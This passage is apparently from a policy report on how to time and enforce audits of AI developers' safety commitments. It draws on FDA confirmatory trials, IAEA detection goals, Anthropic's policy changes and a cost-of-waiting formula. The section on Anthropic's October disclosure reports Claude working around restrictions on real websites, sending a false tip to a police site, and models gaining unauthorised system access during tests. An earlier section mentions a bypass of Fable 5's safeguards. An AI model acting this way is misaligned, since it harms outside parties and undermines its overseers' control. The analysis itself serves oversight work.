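The assessor would have to choose the statements, because a company would offer its best ones. The published results should count each statement as true, false or impossible to check. For conclusions about risk, the assessor should also record what evidence the company had at the time. Otherwise a company that released a model on a weak argument and got lucky would look as reliable as one that had good evidence for its conclusion.

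## Whether checks put off until later are done and acted on

A reviewer who approves Model B provisionally, or who relies on a later fine to punish broken promises, depends on an unfinished check. The assessor may never finish it, the company may rewrite the promise in the meantime, or the model may have spread too far to be withdrawn.

### Drugs sold before their trials are finished

The best figures on postponed checks come from medicine. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted some drugs for serious diseases *accelerated approval*, which lets a company sell a drug based on early evidence, usually a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that suggests but doesn't prove that patients will benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether they do.

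*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined 177 follow-up trials that the FDA required for approvals between 2012 and 2021. The FDA and the drug's manufacturer had agreed on a deadline for each trial, typically three and a half years after approval. By September 2021, 100 of the trials were complete or due.

| Outcome by September 2021 | Trials | Median time past the deadline |
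|---|---|---|
| Settled by the deadline | 46 | – |
| Completed late, or excused by the FDA after the deadline | 27 | 1.0 year |
| Company withdrew the drug for that use after the deadline | 3 | 1.4 years |
| Overdue and still unfinished | 24 | 1.8 years so far |

The companies had agreed to these deadlines, so the figures also measure how often a company keeps a dated promise once its product is on sale. The companies met slightly less than half of the deadlines. Of the 16 trials outside cancer, 15 were late. The public data didn't include the reasons, but Deshmukh and colleagues note that manufacturers face few consequences for delay.

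Most trials eventually produce an answer. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed all 166 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had full approval, 30 had lost their approval and 34 were still waiting. Almost one in four of the settled cases ended in withdrawal. Half of the withdrawals took more than 3.8 years, and a quarter took nearly eight years or longer.

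Drugs with a high clinical benefit tended to get full approval sooner, at a median of 2.3 years compared with 3.9 years for the rest. Tibau and colleagues suggest that doctors and patients treat a late trial as a warning. A reviewer could treat a late AI audit the same way, at least when the company caused the delay.

A completed trial may still not show whether a drug extends survival. Only 34 of the 102 fully approved uses had shown a significant effect on survival. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* describes concern that confirmatory trials often rely on indirect measurements too. An AI audit would have the same weakness if the assessor confirmed that the company had a testing procedure but never checked whether staff followed it.

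### Starting the check before the approval

In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" afterwards. The law also requires companies to report their progress every six months and clarifies how the FDA can withdraw a drug that fails.

The evidence for starting confirmatory trials early looks strong. Tibau and colleagues found that full approval took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already under way at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Companies may start sooner when they have a promising drug, though, so requiring every company to start early might not save the full 2.8-year difference. Only 20 of the 50 trials required for new drugs from 2009 to 2018 were under way at approval, according to *Feasibility of Using Real-world Data to Emulate Postapproval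 Confirmatory Clinical Trials*.

It is too early to tell how much the reform has helped. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* reports the status of 52 required studies of especially promising drugs as of January 2024. Seven had not started, and the approval dates imply that at least one of the seven was for a drug approved after the law passed. The FDA can require studies to start early but doesn't have to. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that by August 2025, 18 of 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed their deadlines. Some of those probably date from before the reform.

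An AI reviewer could adopt the same rule and refuse provisional approval until the assessor has begun fieldwork. A signed contract shouldn't be enough, because in the invented audit the two sides spent 42 days after signing agreeing on scope and access. Model B would qualify because the assessor finished fieldwork on 22 September, but a company that hired its first auditor on 31 December to meet the White House accord's deadline would not.

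The comparison with medicine fails in several ways. A confirmatory trial tests a drug, whereas an audit of commitments checks what a company did. A drug company has to recruit patients and wait for results, while most of an AI auditor's evidence already exists, so AI companies have less excuse for delay. But a drug's formula stays the same, so doctors can still learn about the pill they are prescribing from a trial that finishes five years late. An AI audit that is five months late may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

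Drug companies miss their deadlines even though the FDA can also refuse to approve a drug. Most AI reviewers have no such power, so they should expect delays too. Drug trials that finished late typically took about a year longer than the three and a half years scheduled. If the hypothetical audit overran by the same proportion, its report would arrive on 24 December, more than three weeks after Model B's provisional approval was due to end.

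### A promise that changed before anyone tested it

In the January 2024 figures, the FDA had dropped six of the 52 required studies because they were no longer feasible or would no longer produce useful data. AI commitments can disappear more easily because the company that makes them usually controls their wording.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. ASL-2 covered its models in 2023, and ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic promised to define the tests for each new level before training models at the level below, so it would know which danger signs to look for.

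| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Promised to define its ASL-4 tests before first training an ASL-3 model |
| 31 March 2025 | Dropped that promise, and promised instead to reconsider all its danger thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards |
| 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 22 May 2025 | Released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards |
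| 24 February 2026 | Stopped setting fixed lists of safeguards for future levels |

Anthropic released Opus 4 52 days after dropping its ASL-4 promise, so an assessor working from the policy then in force would have had no such promise to check. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the release with the 2023 policy and argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which the current policy lacked.

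Anthropic recorded the change in the policy's changelog, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't fall naturally into numbered levels, so it made more sense to review the whole list at each upgrade. That is a reasonable argument, and a company should be able to act on it. But the entry on Anthropic's main page of policy updates mentioned only the new promise, not the one it replaced.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke the 2023 promise. It applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them. The promise also concerned training, so it would have fallen due when a model in training first triggered the ASL-3 tests, possibly well before the release. If that happened before 31 March 2025, the promise may still have been in force. Anthropic's dated test results could settle the question, but no outside assessor appears to have reported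 on them.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Opus 4. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards. Because Opus 4 was the first model with ASL-3 safeguards, the earlier, broader standard never applied to any model. If an assessor later found that a skilled employee could copy the weights, they could not have reported it as a breach of the standard.

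### How version 3 turned limits into goals

In May 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains that the policy's first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't have those safeguards ready in time. In version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It now promises to delay dangerous models mainly when it has a significant lead, or when all its close rivals have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched.

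Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had moved slowly, and a company might be unable to reach the highest level of security without their help. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Its studies of biological risk had also taken so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

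thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He objected that Anthropic decides for itself whether its safety arguments are strong enough, and that nothing in the policy automatically stops a release. He also mentioned a defence of the new policy: a risk report that can't block a release is more likely to be candid. There is something in this, since staff who know that a bad finding will stop a launch have a reason to soften it. But readers may then get an honest account of a risk the company has already taken. In 2023 Anthropic itself recommended that missed safety deadlines should affect a company's ability to keep training models and "ship products on time".

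The rewritten policy gives an assessor more procedures to check and fewer limits. An assessor can check whether a risk report came out within six months of the last one and whether at least 200 employees received it unredacted, but can't easily audit whether an argument was "strong". The policy also calls for an outside review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments. This would be the closest thing yet to an audit of a leading developer's promises, though it would not cover "substantive outcomes", and the policy doesn't say whether Anthropic will publish it.

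### Freezing the text for an audit

To handle changing commitments, an assessor can get a dated copy of every commitment from the company at the start of each period and judge the whole period against that copy. The company can still change its policy and follow the new version, in which case the assessor reports what it found under both versions.

In the running example, the assessor compared dates for 12 versions of Model A and found that one test record had no date. Suppose that in April the company had changed its promise from testing "any updated version" to testing "any major updated version". It could then call the version with the undated record minor, and the report would no longer include the exception. If the text of the promise is frozen, the report still includes the exception, next to the company's explanation.

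Freezing the text used for an audit doesn't force a company to keep following a bad rule. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. An assessor would have reported that it missed that deadline but met the six-month one that replaced it, and readers could then decide whether the lapse mattered. An audit of January to June 2026 would have used the May 2025 policy and listed any promises in it that Anthropic stopped keeping after the February rewrite.

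A half-yearly freeze won't protect promises that depend on an event that may be years away. Anthropic's ASL-4 promise lasted about 18 months. Three half-yearly audits could each have correctly reported that it was not yet due, and the company could then have dropped it.

A company that wants to withdraw such a promise should therefore first have the assessor report how soon the promise would fall due and whether the company was ready to keep it. In March 2025, an assessor would have had to report whether any model in training was approaching ASL-3 and whether the ASL-4 tests existed. Anthropic could still have dropped the promise, but people outside the company would have known what it was giving up.

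### What happened when the government withdrew two models

Even a finished audit of a real promise achieves little if nobody can act on the result. The United States showed in June 2026 that a government can take a model off the market within hours.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On the evening of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it cut off access for everyone.

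Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the order gave no details of the security concern, and argued that a narrow way around the safeguards was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often.

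The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. In a letter described by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce".

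The withdrawal came unusually early, when customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. If an audit report arrived in a model's sixth month, many businesses would depend on the model, and a government might hesitate to act on the report. The withdrawal also went further than the order required. A company that knows who its customers are, as the conditions for Model B require, could cut off only the users covered by an order.

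The government did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a commitment, so the episode doesn't show that a model would be withdrawn because an auditor found skipped tests or poorly secured weights. The settlement also added more promises to check. Anthropic agreed to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and said it was setting up a team to monitor reports of new bypasses around the clock.

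### Why nobody can recall published weights

None of this would have worked if Anthropic had published the weights, because users would have kept the copies they had downloaded. Anthropic could not have fixed those copies with its new filter either, because the filter is a separate system that people running their own copies could leave out.

The Chinese lab Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 and made the weights public on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). During those 12 days, a bad finding could still have stopped the release of the weights. Afterwards, a regulator could fine Moonshot or order cloud companies to stop offering the model, but couldn't get the weights back.

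The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%. This safeguard remains in the model when the weights are released. But if an assessor discovered in December that Moonshot had missed some of the material, the company could only clean the data for its next model. Anyone who wants to verify such a claim has to do it before the weights are public.

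### Anthropic's October disclosure

Finding a problem late can still prevent it from happening again. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

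In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this 70 to 100 days later. Fortune reported that the police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The harm seems to have been small, because the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal.

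Anthropic had already been looking for such problems. At the end of July it disclosed that models including Mythos 5 had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company then built a filter that detects when a model tries aggressively to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models and found several faults in the test environments, but none that had led a model to compromise an outside system. A search limited to unreleased models would not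 have covered Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale.

After the October findings, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should prevent a repeat during testing. But the disclosure also covered Claude's everyday use inside the company, which a suspension limited to evaluations would not change.

The police complaint also points to a weakness in reporting deadlines that run from discovery. If a company takes two months to notice an incident and reports it the next day, it still meets a rule that allows 15 days from discovery. The invented developer's promise runs from the day of the incident, so the same report would be too late. An assessor should therefore record when each incident happened, when the company noticed it and when it told anyone.

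## How much delay can be tolerated

The Philadelphia police thought two months was too long to wait to hear about one false tip. Whether 138 days is too long to wait for an audit depends on how quickly its findings go out of date and how much harm a breach could do before anyone discovers it.

### How quickly findings go out of date

Gomez and colleagues compare how fast findings age for three kinds of audit and suggest how often to repeat each one.

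| What the audit examines | How fast findings age | Why | How often to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's behaviour, such as whether its filters block dangerous requests | Fast | People find new ways around safeguards, and developers change the models | Up to four times a year |
| Security and monitoring systems, such as who can copy the weights | Moderately | Companies rebuild these systems less often than they change models | Yearly for stable controls, continuously for ones that change quickly |
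| Governance, such as who can stop a release | Slowly | Companies seldom change who decides what | Yearly |

These ratings are judgements, but a later experiment supports the first row. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked language models whether to invest in a startup, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini first tested four models in September 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used to reach it. The fourth kept its name but behaved differently. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but by about four-fifths as much as before. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of an AI hiring tool for up to a year. After that long, none of the four models Facchini tested was still available and unchanged.

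The successors to these models had the same bias, though its size and form differed. A reviewer may therefore learn more from an old bad result than from an old good one. If Model A helped testers design a pathogen, they should look for the same fault in Model B, but Model B might help even if Model A refused. Facchini expects faults to persist only when a whole class of models shares them, so a flaw peculiar to Model A could be absent from Model B.

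Published research also lags behind new models. In the 40 studies Iacono (2026) examined for *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old at publication. Iacono didn't choose the studies at random, so the figure may not hold for the whole field. Iacono suggests judging each claim separately, because a single release can overturn a ranking of models, while a finding about how people or institutions use them may last much longer.

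It is hardest to judge how quickly security findings go out of date. Gomez and colleagues think they age moderately fast, whereas Brundage and colleagues list a company's overall security among the slow-changing things that need a deep check once or twice a year. Both can be right, because a company may keep the same security team for years and still change a setting in a minute. One such setting disabled Anthropic's biological filters on its feedback platforms for eleven months.

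A security finding can also go out of date even if the company changes nothing. Gomez and colleagues note that in August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Defences that held against attackers who closely direct the AI might fail against such a campaign.

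Governance findings stay valid longest, but a reviewer can learn less from them about actual danger. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures before attackers exploited a known flaw it had not patched in 2017.

### What old findings are worth for Model B

If staff tested one version of Model A on time in May, that will still be true in ten years, but it will become less useful as a guide to Model B. The shelf lives below are judgements for the running example.

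| Commitment | What a reviewer of Model B can learn from a finding about January to June | Shelf life as a guide |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the model weights | Whether the access rules and logs worked, if both models' weights are on the same systems | Three months, or until the systems change |
| Test before staff use | Whether staff usually follow the procedure, but not whether they tested Model B | About a year for the procedure; none for the test of a new version |
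| Report incidents within 15 days | Whether the people who handle incidents report them promptly | About a year, or until the company reorganises that team |

On this timetable, the security finding goes out of date before anyone reads it. The audit covers conduct up to 30 June, so a finding that stays current for three months expires on 30 September, but the report arrives on 15 November. Agreeing on scope and access early would bring the report forward to 4 October, which is still too late.

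A quarterly rapid review that reports after 42 days would give the reviewer a current security finding just over half the time. Monthly reports from an embedded assessor would always give the reviewer one. If security findings stay current for six months instead, as Brundage and colleagues' schedule might suggest, the half-yearly audit would provide a current one about a quarter of the time. That audit's finding about incidents would always be current, because the latest verified day is always less than a year old.

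A reviewer can accept a slow audit of how the company handles incidents but needs a much faster check on its security. A company that covers both in one report must either produce the whole report at the faster pace or accept that the security findings will be out of date.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Nuclear inspectors base their deadlines on how soon the harm they are trying to prevent could happen. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't secretly divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its glossary of safeguards terms defines *conversion time* as the time a country would need to turn a nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA estimates this time pessimistically, assuming that the country has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process and made every other part of the weapon. The estimates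 exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

The IAEA then sets goals for how soon it should detect a diversion, so that detection takes roughly as long as conversion. The 2001 edition of the glossary gives these goals:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unused compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
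| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals determine how often inspectors visit. They concern a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA may allow itself more time in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. An AI regulator could similarly allow longer gaps between checks for a company whose assessor had searched for copies of the weights missing from the company's list. A run of clean reports about the listed copies wouldn't be enough to justify longer gaps.

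Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argued that the one-month goal was too long and also too short. Cochran found the estimate of 7–10 days for turning metal into bomb parts plausible, because Los Alamos probably made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. An inspector who takes a month to notice missing metal could therefore be about three weeks late. A month is also too short for diplomats to stop the country, or even for the IAEA's staff to report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council. Cochran added that inspectors visited less often than the goals implied, because the IAEA lacked resources and member countries resisted.

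An AI audit has to finish early enough for someone to act on it. If a board needs ten days to meet and withdraw a model, it needs the audit's findings at least ten days before the harm becomes irreversible.

### What happens when inspectors miss a deadline

The IAEA stopped its inspections in Iran in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation in July. On 30 July the IAEA reminded Iran that the goal was to check highly enriched uranium within one month and that the check was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

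By June 2026, inspectors had not verified Iran's enriched uranium for nearly a year. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where the material was, and could no longer establish the stockpile's size or location. The stockpile had included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, or about ten significant quantities. In November, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities.

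The deadline gave the IAEA a date after which it could call the check overdue, though it did not get inspectors back in. The IAEA also told its board that it could offer no assurance about Iran's programme until inspections fully resumed. Saying only that inspectors had found no evidence of diversion would have been misleading. Likewise, an AI assessor who misses a deadline should stop vouching for the last clean finding, even without evidence of a breach.

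The invented company's missing logs for 9–11 March are a small loss of continuity, but nobody can find out from later logs, even perfect ones, who copied the weights in those three days.

### How soon a broken promise could do lasting harm

For an AI commitment, the equivalent of conversion time is the time between a breach and irreversible harm. This differs widely across the three promises.

A thief with enough computing power might be able to use stolen weights within days, so catching a theft in time takes daily comparisons of the logs, not periodic audits. Audits are more useful for finding the weakness that usually precedes a theft. If too many employees can copy the weights, for example, months may pass before one of them does.

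In the invented example, staff began using Model B on 11 August, 51 days before its planned release on 1 October. If the danger came from public release, an assessor had those 51 days, minus the time the reviewer needed to act, to discover a skipped test. If the danger came from the company's own use of the model, it began on 11 August, which left no time for delay.

A late incident report does lasting harm if the same fault causes another incident before anyone hears the warning. The second incident could happen a day later if other companies use the same software, or much later if the fault is rare.

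*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates comparable times for agreements between countries. It models two rival powers that agree to pause AI development, though one might secretly continue. The other needs to discover this and respond before the cheat matches the most advanced AI developed before the pause. In Gan's example, the time available falls from 12 months to 5.7 months over the first two years of the pause, because both countries keep adding computing power, which could let the cheat progress faster.

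Shorter warning requires more monitoring, which costs more. In the same example, the countries can sustain the agreement voluntarily for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they are not forecasts.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much notice a country should give before leaving such an agreement, so that the others have time to respond. It compares possible notice periods with the time needed to build a large AI data centre, which was about four months in the fastest case so far. About 28% of 86 existing international agreements required four months' notice or less.

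The hypothetical audit's 138-day lag is longer than four months. It would fit within Gan's 5.7 months but leave only about five weeks to respond. A developer that breaks a promise would probably need less time than either period, since it already has its data centres and models.

Gan's general point also applies to companies. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists the same conversion times as the 2001 edition, but a deadline for AI audits could become too generous within a year or two as models improve.

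### When waiting is worth the cost

A reviewer can compare the cost of waiting with the harm that waiting might prevent. The model below is a simple illustration with invented numbers and no published source. Costs and harms are in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the company has seriously broken a commitment |
| *d* | Share of such breaches that the audit catches |
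| *H* | Irreversible harm from releasing the model despite a breach |
| *h* | Further harm each month while the model is on sale and the breach goes unnoticed |
| *c* | Cost of each month of waiting, to customers as well as the company |
| *t* | Remaining wait, in months |

Holding the model for *t* months costs *ct*. The delay may let the reviewer prevent the irreversible harm *H*, but only if there is a breach and the audit catches it, so its expected benefit is *dpH*.

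Holding the model also prevents the monthly harm during the wait, which is worth *pht* on average. This part doesn't depend on *d*, because a model that nobody can use does no harm to customers whether or not the assessor would have found the breach. Holding is therefore worth it if:

*ct* < *dpH* + *pht*

Subtracting *pht* from both sides and dividing by *c* − *ph* gives the longest wait worth accepting:

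*t* < *dpH* ÷ (*c* − *ph*)

The division works only if *c* is greater than *ph*. If *ph* is at least as large as *c*, each month of waiting prevents at least as much harm as it causes, so the reviewer should hold back the model however long the audit takes.

Suppose the reviewer of Model B worries that staff have been leaving out the hardest safety tests. Let *p* = 0.1, *d* = 1, *H* = 100, *h* = 2 and *c* = 5. The longest worthwhile wait is 10 ÷ 4.8, or about 2.1 months. The report is due in 45 days, or 1.5 months, so Model B's release is held until then. The loss from the delay is 7.5, which is less than the 10.3 in harm it prevents on average.

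The table changes one number at a time.

| Situation | Change | Longest worthwhile wait | Decision on Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | – | 2.1 months | Wait |
| Executives sign a strong attestation | *p* = 0.05 | 1.0 month | Release provisionally |
| The audit catches only half of breaches | *d* = 0.5 | 1.0 month | Release |
| An undated test record makes the reviewer more suspicious | *p* = 0.2 | 4.3 months | Wait |
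| The company plans to publish the weights, so it can't recall the model | *H* = 300 | 6.3 months | Wait |
| The breach would only be a few late incident reports | *H* = 5 | 3 days | Release |
| A breach would do severe harm every month | *h* = 50 | No limit | Wait |

The attestation and the weaker audit lead to almost the same limit, but for different reasons. A convincing attestation gives the reviewer grounds to think that Model B is safer. With a weaker audit, Model B is as dangerous as before and waiting achieves less, so the reviewer should look for a better check or impose stricter conditions, and should not treat the shorter limit as reassuring.

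No assessor catches every breach. When the IAEA plans its checks of nuclear accounts, it uses a 90% chance of detection where it wants a high probability and 20% where a low one is enough. With *d* at 90%, the limit would be 1.9 months, so Model B's release would still have to wait. With *d* at 20%, the limit would be less than two weeks.

A board might decide differently from a regulator. The board can read the findings on 1 November, after a 31-day wait. With the strong attestation, the limit on delay is also about 31 days, so the arguments for holding and releasing the model are almost equally strong. If the company had agreed on scope and access before July, the wait would be three days, and the board should hold the model even with the attestation.

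### Choosing numbers for the model

The reviewer should count only harm that holding the release would prevent. If the breach is a theft of Model A's weights in March, *H* is close to zero, because holding Model B won't get them back.

The decision also depends on how quickly the harm builds up. The formula assumes that a breach does all of the irreversible harm *H* even if the model is released only a day before the report. This is roughly true for published weights. For a model on the company's own computers, more of the harm depends on how long people can use it, so more of it belongs in *h*. If *H* is zero, the length of the wait doesn't affect the decision, and the reviewer should hold the model if *ph* exceeds *c* and release it if *ph* is less than *c*.

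The formula depends only on how the harms compare with the cost of waiting, which helps because it is difficult to put a price on a catastrophe. In the starting case, *H* is 20 times *c*. Ignoring the monthly harm *h*, the reviewer would accept up to 20 months of delay if a breach were certain and waiting were sure to prevent the irreversible harm. With a 10% chance of a breach, the limit is a tenth of that, or two months, and including *h* raises it to 2.1 months.

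The reviewer could also calculate how likely a breach would have to be to justify a given wait. With the other numbers unchanged, a 1.5-month wait is justified if the chance of a breach is at least about 7%. A reviewer may not know whether the true chance is 10% or 15%, but either would justify holding Model B.

The same formula can help judge conditions on a provisional approval. If limiting Model B to 5,000 customers reduced the harms and benefits of release by the same proportion, the longest worthwhile wait would not change. The limit makes early release more attractive only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. The company could do this by admitting businesses whose identities it has confirmed and excluding anonymous users, for example.

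### What the model leaves out

Holding Model B could lose the company sales and also increase the total harm, because customers might switch to a rival that makes fewer safety promises. Gan finds a similar effect between countries. In one calculation, limiting the leading country's monthly risk lowers its own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one, because its rival continues at full speed.

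Gan also gives a reason to worry less about short delays. A rival that learns from the leader progresses more slowly when the leader stops. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely. A company under a release hold can continue its research, so a 45-day hold may shorten its lead by less than 45 days, though it would still lose customers and revenue.

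The formula also gives a dishonest company a reason to slow the audit. In the starting case, adding 18 days would let the company push the remaining wait past the limit, and the reviewer would then release the model. The reviewer should not count any days of delay that the company caused, and should treat unexplained delay as evidence of a breach. If the delay raised *p* from 10% to 15%, the limit would rise to 3.2 months and the tactic would fail. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the assessor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

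False alarms are also missing. An assessor might wrongly report a breach, and the company would then lose further sales while disproving the finding. The IAEA usually sets the chance of a false alarm in its statistical tests at 5% or less, but AI assessors have no comparable target.

Nobody has measured any of the five numbers for a real developer. Full audits of commitments would provide the first estimates of *p*. An assessor could estimate *d* by having the company plant false records and counting how many the assessor's team found. Until then, the reviewer should publish the numbers behind each decision so that others can dispute them.

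### A cap on open commitments

The formula covers one release at a time, so a reviewer could make a series of reasonable decisions and still accumulate too much risk. Suppose strong attestations reduce the chance of a serious breach to 5% for each release, and every release goes ahead. If breaches are independent, the chance that at least one of four releases without a finished audit involved a serious breach is about 19%. If all four models depend on the same procedure and would share any breach, the chance stays at 5%, but a breach would put four faulty models on the market instead of one.

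A cap on open commitments would stop this, but counting the commitments themselves would be a mistake. A company could combine ten promises into one vague promise and count it once, and the promise to protect the weights would always be open.

Counting releases would be better. For each important commitment, the reviewer could cap the number of models a company may release after the last day covered by an assessor's verification. Under a cap of two, a third model would have to wait for the next report.

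The table applies this to the invented company, which has a new model ready every 80 days after Model B. In this example, an assessor has already verified the company's conduct up to the end of the previous year, so Model A, released on 1 January, counts towards the cap.

| Model ready | Cap of two, reports after 138 days | Cap of two, reports after 96 days | Cap of three, reports after 138 days |
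|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October (Model B) | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 20 December | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10 March | 69 days | 27 days | No wait |
| 29 May | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 17 August | 90 days | 48 days | No wait |
| 5 November | 10 days | No wait | 10 days |

With the slow audit, a cap of two delays half of the models. Agreeing on scope and access early cuts the total delay from 169 days to 75, so the company has a strong reason to do it. A cap of three delays only the November model, by ten days. With monthly reports from an embedded assessor, even a cap of one would never delay a model, because the latest verified day is always more recent than the previous release.

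The cap should depend on how much harm a breach could do. A lag of one or two releases may be the most a reviewer should accept for a promise to test for biological dangers, while three or four would be reasonable for a promise to publish incident reports on time. The reviewer could also raise the cap for a company after a thorough audit finds nothing seriously wrong, as the IAEA allows longer detection times in some countries.

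A company would try to describe its releases as minor so that they didn't count toward its cap. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new certificate. Until there is, the assessor should decide which releases count, and include models that only staff use. Otherwise a company that had reached its cap could keep its next model for internal research and use it to build the one after.

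The company might also respond by making fewer, larger releases. Reviewers would then have fewer decisions to make, but each model would differ more from the last, so old test results would be even less useful. Urgent repairs need an exception. If Model A turns out to help people build weapons and Model B fixes the fault, making customers wait for an audit would keep the more dangerous model in use. The company should still have to show that the new version fixes the fault, and that version should count towards the cap when the next model is ready.
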